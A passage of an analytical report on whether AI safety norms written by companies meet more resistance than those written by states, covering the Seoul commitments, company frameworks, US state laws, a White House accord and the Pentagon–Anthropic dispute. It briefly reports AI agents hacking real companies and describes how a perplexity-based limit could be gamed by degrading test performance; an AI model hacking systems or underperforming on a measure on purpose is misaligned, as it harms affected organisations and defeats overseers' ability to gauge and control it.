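Most of these texts are not about the safety of frontier AI. The military declarations cover weapons and command decisions, and the Paris and New Delhi texts are mainly about access, development and the public interest. The UN's civilian resolutions deal with development and the UN's own institutions. The American resolution of March 2024 encouraged testing for risks before deployment, but it covered AI systems in general, set no threshold and placed no obligation on any developer.

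The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Governments agreed in the Seoul ministerial statement to work on thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe. The 2026 coalition appeal by Finland and Norway goes further than either summit text by asking for testing before deployment.

No one has put the wording of any of the three to the General Assembly, so p(universal) is unknown for all of them. The summit figures still set an upper limit on the discount. No more than 100 per cent of the invited states could endorse a text at the UN, which means that

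D ≤ 1 − p(club)

| Text | Share of states present that endorsed it | Largest possible discount |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 29 of 29 | 0 points |
| Seoul ministerial statement | 28 of about 30 | About 7 points |
| Paris statement | About 60 of 100 | About 40 points |
| REAIM text, A Coruña | 35 of 85 | 59 points |

The discount among the states present was therefore between zero and about 7 points for the two frontier safety texts from summits. The limit for the Paris and A Coruña texts is too loose to be very useful.

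The discount was likely to be low because the hosts chose which governments to invite. Britain invited 27 other countries and the EU to Bletchley and settled the wording with them in advance. A host who invites only governments that are ready to sign will always get a discount of zero. The other 165 UN members were not asked to sign. The two texts also required very little of the governments that signed. Scharpf argues that the need for legitimacy grows with the interests at stake. If he is right, states could object far more to the forum for a binding limit on training than they did to the forum for a shared statement of concern.

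The calculation also counts all states equally, even though China's endorsement matters more for frontier safety than almost any other country's. China is the only state known to have refused in Seoul, and it gave no reason that would show whether the UN could have secured its endorsement.

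## Do commitments led by AI companies meet the same resistance

Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments while ministers in Seoul worked on a separate statement that China declined to sign. No parliament or foreign ministry had to approve the commitments. A developer can start testing whether its next model could help with biological weapons as soon as it decides to.

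The legitimacy discount counts endorsements by states, so it doesn't fit company-led commitments well. Suppose a company that does a fifth of the world's frontier training adopts 60 days of testing, which it can do without anyone else's signature. By the rough measure from the earlier example, E = 60 × 0.2 = 12, compared with 5 for the text that all 193 UN members negotiated.

To get beyond 12, the company needs others to act. Competitors have to adopt the rule, lawmakers may make it a legal requirement, and foreign governments may accept it as protection for their citizens or write their own rules. Any of them could reject the rule because a company wrote it.

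### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments in May 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, notes that they drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The forum was a summit, but three companies supplied much of the template. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to:

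- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Foreign governments have almost no part in these commitments. Companies should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where each company has its headquarters. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as civil society and the public help to assess the risks. If Kenyans use an American model, their government could read that explanation, but the commitments don't guarantee it any input.

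Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, which made 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 that had published a framework by late 2025. They sort by home country as follows:

| Home country | Companies that signed | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
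| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

Nine of the 11 American companies kept the promise, compared with three of the nine others. This gap may not reflect foreign resistance to an American template, since all nine non-American companies had publicly agreed to it, and several were smaller or further from the frontier. France's Mistral had no framework, although the French government hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due. Two of the eight companies without one had done something related: IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

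Three of the 12 companies had frameworks before Seoul, so the commitments can have led to at most nine frameworks. An update to the summit series' scientific report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, so the Paris deadline probably helped.

Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many drawn from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. The researchers accept that this may be natural in such a young field, but they found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word.

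A company can also rewrite its own norm without the agreement of anyone outside it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The first 2026 version dropped the promise that Anthropic would unilaterally stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Frequent revision is useful when the technology changes every few months, and states that join a club late would want the same freedom to revise its rules.

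### Chinese companies sign a pledge at home

The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed at the time. Seven months later, in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) compared the two texts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* and found similar promises, sometimes in identical language. In both, companies promise to have testers try to make their models misbehave and to be open about what the models can do.

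Singer explains that an idea's legitimacy in China lasts longer if people can trace it to Chinese roots, which is close to what Acharya called norm localisation. This is also the closest thing in this field to moving a company text from one forum to another, and the number of Chinese signatories rose from one to 17.

The Chinese text also differs from Seoul's in content and sponsor. It adds promises on data security and open-source models, but it lacks Seoul's central demand for thresholds that a company must not cross. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found such limits too restrictive when it wanted to encourage the industry. The sponsor was an industry alliance guided by a ministry that regulates these companies, so refusing would have been riskier than ignoring an email from Britain. If Chinese companies did discount the Seoul text, it was probably because the text was foreign, since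 the one they preferred also came from an industry body.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments had published a framework by November 2025. A year later Zhipu, now called Z.AI, wrote one with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers models that anyone can download. It recommends stricter thresholds before release for these models than for those that stay on the developer's servers, because a developer can't withdraw a downloadable model or watch how people use it. Its red lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control, and come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab.

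The guidance is for the whole industry, so it doesn't quite keep Zhipu's promise to publish its own framework. Tse and colleagues support their approach by citing the UN's scientific panel, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and a Chinese standards committee. A Chinese company may find a UN reference easier to defend at home than an American one, though Tse and colleagues don't give this as their reason for citing the UN panel.

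Other Chinese developers took safety steps in 2026 without any international text to sign. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, report a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, sees the heads of Chinese and American laboratories converging on the need for safety evaluation.

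Chinese companies have a reason to distrust bodies that their American rivals run. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to catch Chinese competitors who copy their models' abilities. The Forum also publishes guidance on risk thresholds, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. A Chinese developer might reasonably hesitate to adopt safety guidance from an organisation that its rivals also use to catch copying, though no Chinese company is known to have refused guidance for that reason.

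### How company frameworks became law

Lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels adopted the companies' practice of publishing safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In the law's findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already adopted such frameworks as good practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The legislature saw the companies' authorship as a reason to adopt the practice, but objected to leaving it to their discretion.

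The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Comparing the code and the Act with the Seoul text shows which of the Seoul commitments they include.

| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Two governments, with company frameworks as a template | State legislature | Independent experts chosen by the European Commission |
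| Thresholds | The company sets levels of intolerable risk | The company describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk | The company defines tiers of risk and what it will accept |
| If the risk is too high | The company won't develop or deploy the model | The company reviews its assessment when it decides whether to deploy | The company goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable |
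| Changes to the framework | A public explanation | A public explanation within 30 days | A copy to the EU's AI Office |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, New York and Illinois, the company still decides how much risk is too much. California added a penalty but left out the Seoul text's strongest promise, not to deploy a model if its risks are too high. New York's legislature voted for a similar restriction in June 2025, a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed it. The resulting RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The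 Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws are evidence that lawmakers do not discount norms because companies wrote them, at least in places with a large AI industry or a large market. Legislators may have copied the companies because companies lobby them and because a rule that the industry already follows meets less opposition, but even then private authorship would have helped the norm to spread. The laws also inherit the frameworks' weaknesses. A company's duty to follow its own policy is only as strict as the policy, and a prosecutor will have trouble proving that a company broke a promise when Stelling and colleagues could not establish exactly what it required.

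Some lawmakers regard company promises as insufficient. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state laws described recent incidents in which AI agents hacked real companies as a warning shot. Their complaint was about results, specifically whether developers can control their models.

Companies can also object when a public body writes the norms. Meta had joined the Seoul commitments and published a framework, but it refused to sign the EU code because it said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Mistral signed the code, which requires a framework, even though it had not written the one it promised in Seoul. Meta's reasons were about the code's content, and Mistral sells in Europe, where the duties behind the code apply whether or not a company signs.

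### The White House accord

The Trump administration prefers that companies write the rules. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page text that uses the administration's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

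1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should aim to have met by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

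The accord's provisions on audits and boards go further than the Seoul text's, but none of its four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. The companies also hire their own auditors, an arrangement that has long caused problems in financial auditing.

Its reach is also much smaller. The six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) are all American, and all had joined the Seoul commitments. The other 14 Seoul companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign. The accord gives foreign governments no role. In this it resembles the agreements that the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported in May, under which Google, Microsoft and xAI give a US federal centre early access to their models.

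The accord might still become law. It says governments may eventually want to codify the measures, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this. An administration that rejects global governance of AI at the UN would then be making a national rule out of a text it agreed with six companies. It evidently thinks companies have more legitimacy to write AI norms than the General Assembly does.

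### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government resisted when a company's rule applied to its own use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage.

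In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

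This is the clearest case of a state refusing a norm that a company made, and at least three motives could explain it.

- The Pentagon may have disliked the content, because it wanted the freedom to use Claude in those ways.
- It may have thought that a supplier has no authority over lawful military operations. This would be a mandate objection, and the argument that won in September is close to it, since a company that can alter or restrict a model in use is a problem for an army however sensible its limits are.
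- It may have wanted to punish a critic. The August ruling found that motive behind the parallel designation.

If Congress passed the same two limits and the Pentagon accepted them without a fight, that would suggest the Pentagon had objected to a company writing them. The case shows that a government can object to a company's control over how the government uses a model. But because Congress has not passed the limits, the case does not show how much support they lost because a company wrote them.

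Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House accord. The administration objected to Anthropic writing rules for the state, but not to it writing rules for AI companies.

The dispute also produced an unusually clear objection to companies writing the rules, though not from a government. In the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, noted that a private company appeared to care more about ethical limits than the world's most powerful military did. She found this troubling and argued that such companies should not be writing the rules at all. In the earlier model, her position corresponds to a high v and a low L.

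### What foreign governments have said

No foreign government is known to have rejected the Seoul commitments, the American frameworks or the accord because companies wrote them. Nobody asks foreign governments to endorse such texts, so they have no occasion to reject them.

China came closest to objecting to companies leading such commitments when its foreign ministry told the American executives that no enterprise could solve the problem alone, and Russia has complained of dictation by corporations. Both governments also dislike the United States, where these companies are based, so it is hard to say how much they object to company leadership itself.

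Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts ask why the United States keeps presenting itself as the leader of the conversation on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal law. They believe China already has a fairly complete system of rules. A foreign government could raise the same objection to any company framework, since a voluntary promise is less reassuring when the company's own government would not enforce it.

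Yet a Chinese-led study by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh treats American company frameworks as useful practice, listing those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta beside the Chinese industry pledge as examples of self-regulation. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the report, which recommends a system centred on the UN. The contributors apparently saw no contradiction in borrowing from companies while wanting states to have the final say.

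### A limit that laboratories would set together

A company policy covers only the company that adopts it, and competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it is stricter than the others. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) argued that no laboratory can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors.

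Not all the signatories wanted the US government to act first. In one of the signatories' comments on the statement, quoted by The Decoder, John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he would prefer the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something of this kind. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. Pachocki suggested *perplexity* as the measure. It describes how well a model predicts text:

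perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words (in practice, pieces of words) in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. An agreed limit would therefore be a floor that no company could go below without further safeguards.

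Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it a far better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity floor could keep improving its models this way. It could also train a model to predict the test text slightly worse while leaving its other skills intact.

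Kaplan objected to the proposal's content and offered to work on it with a direct competitor. Under the table of tests for excuses, this is how people behave when the forum is not the obstacle. But this was one exchange between two companies, less than a week after the proposal, and no foreign government's reaction to it is known. A limit agreed between American companies would also need Chinese developers to accept it, and they might suspect the leading companies of choosing a level that suited themselves.

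### Does private authorship make acceptance harder?

There is a good argument that commitments led by AI companies should meet at least as much resistance as those made by a club of states. Both give outside states no say, since the Seoul commitments mention only home governments by name. But a company also has an interest in weak rules, because it loses money if it sets a low threshold and gains time if it sets a vague one. Governments that host an AI industry share that interest only in part. If outside states care about both their exclusion and this conflict of interest, they should discount a company's text more than a club's.

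The opposite argument is that states care less about where a norm comes from when whoever wrote it knows the subject and controls the outcome. Engineers at Anthropic or Google can tell whether a test for dangerous abilities works, which most diplomats can't. States that objected to ICANN kept using its domain names, though skipping a safety test is much easier than leaving the internet.

*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) explains why both arguments have some force. In this review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, objects to how often Maas writes that "we" should act. States and companies hold different kinds of power. States can close markets, control the supply of chips and impose costs, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Neither can do the other's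 part, and neither has much incentive to use its power for a common purpose.

One of Chesterman's examples is the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which governments commit themselves to digital laws that respect human rights but can only "call on" companies to respect those rights. He also notes that state power can be erratic. The Biden administration adopted export controls on the most advanced models, and its successor declined to enforce them. Chesterman doesn't offer the UN as the answer, which is more telling because he was principal researcher for the UN Advisory Body.

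His account explains why a company's norm can take effect without any state's approval, but that doesn't mean states accept the norm. The Pentagon had little control over how Anthropic built Claude, but as a customer it could still refuse the limits and penalise the company. A foreign government could do the same by closing its market. Control over the model lets a company enforce its norm internally, much as the EU's border charge lets it make Indian steelmakers comply.

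In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a way to keep the expertise while reducing the conflict of interest. A government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete, and the government would supervise them to stop them from lowering their standards to attract developers. These bodies would also solve a legal problem for proposals like OpenAI's, because competitors who share information directly risk breaking antitrust law.

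The scheme addresses the complaint that companies assess their own work, if the safeguards work. It does not improve representation, since one government would choose the certifiers. A foreign victim of misuse, in Kenya or Brazil for example, might even be worse off, because the developer would have a defence in an American court that the victim's own legislature had never agreed to.

The public seems to care only slightly, judging by Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. What people in positions of responsibility have done is more varied:

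| Audience | What happened | Is there a discount for private authorship? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outside China | 17 joined the Seoul text, and 12 of them published frameworks | No evidence of one |
| Chinese companies | One joined Seoul at first, and 17 signed a similar domestic pledge | Plausible only for foreign authorship |
| Lawmakers | Three American states and the EU built on company practice | The evidence points the other way |
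| The US government | It signed the accord but refused Anthropic's limits on its own conduct | An objection is clear, its size unknown |
| Foreign governments | China and Russia complained about companies' influence, but nobody asked governments to endorse a text | Plausible for those two, no evidence for the rest |

From 2027, the audits under the White House accord could better test whether states object to the companies' role. A regulator in Brussels, Seoul or Brasília might receive a report on an American model from an auditor hired by the developer. If the regulator rejected the report but accepted the same auditor's findings when a public body commissioned the work, the company's role was the obstacle. If it still wanted a different auditor or stricter tests, it would be objecting to something other than the company's role.
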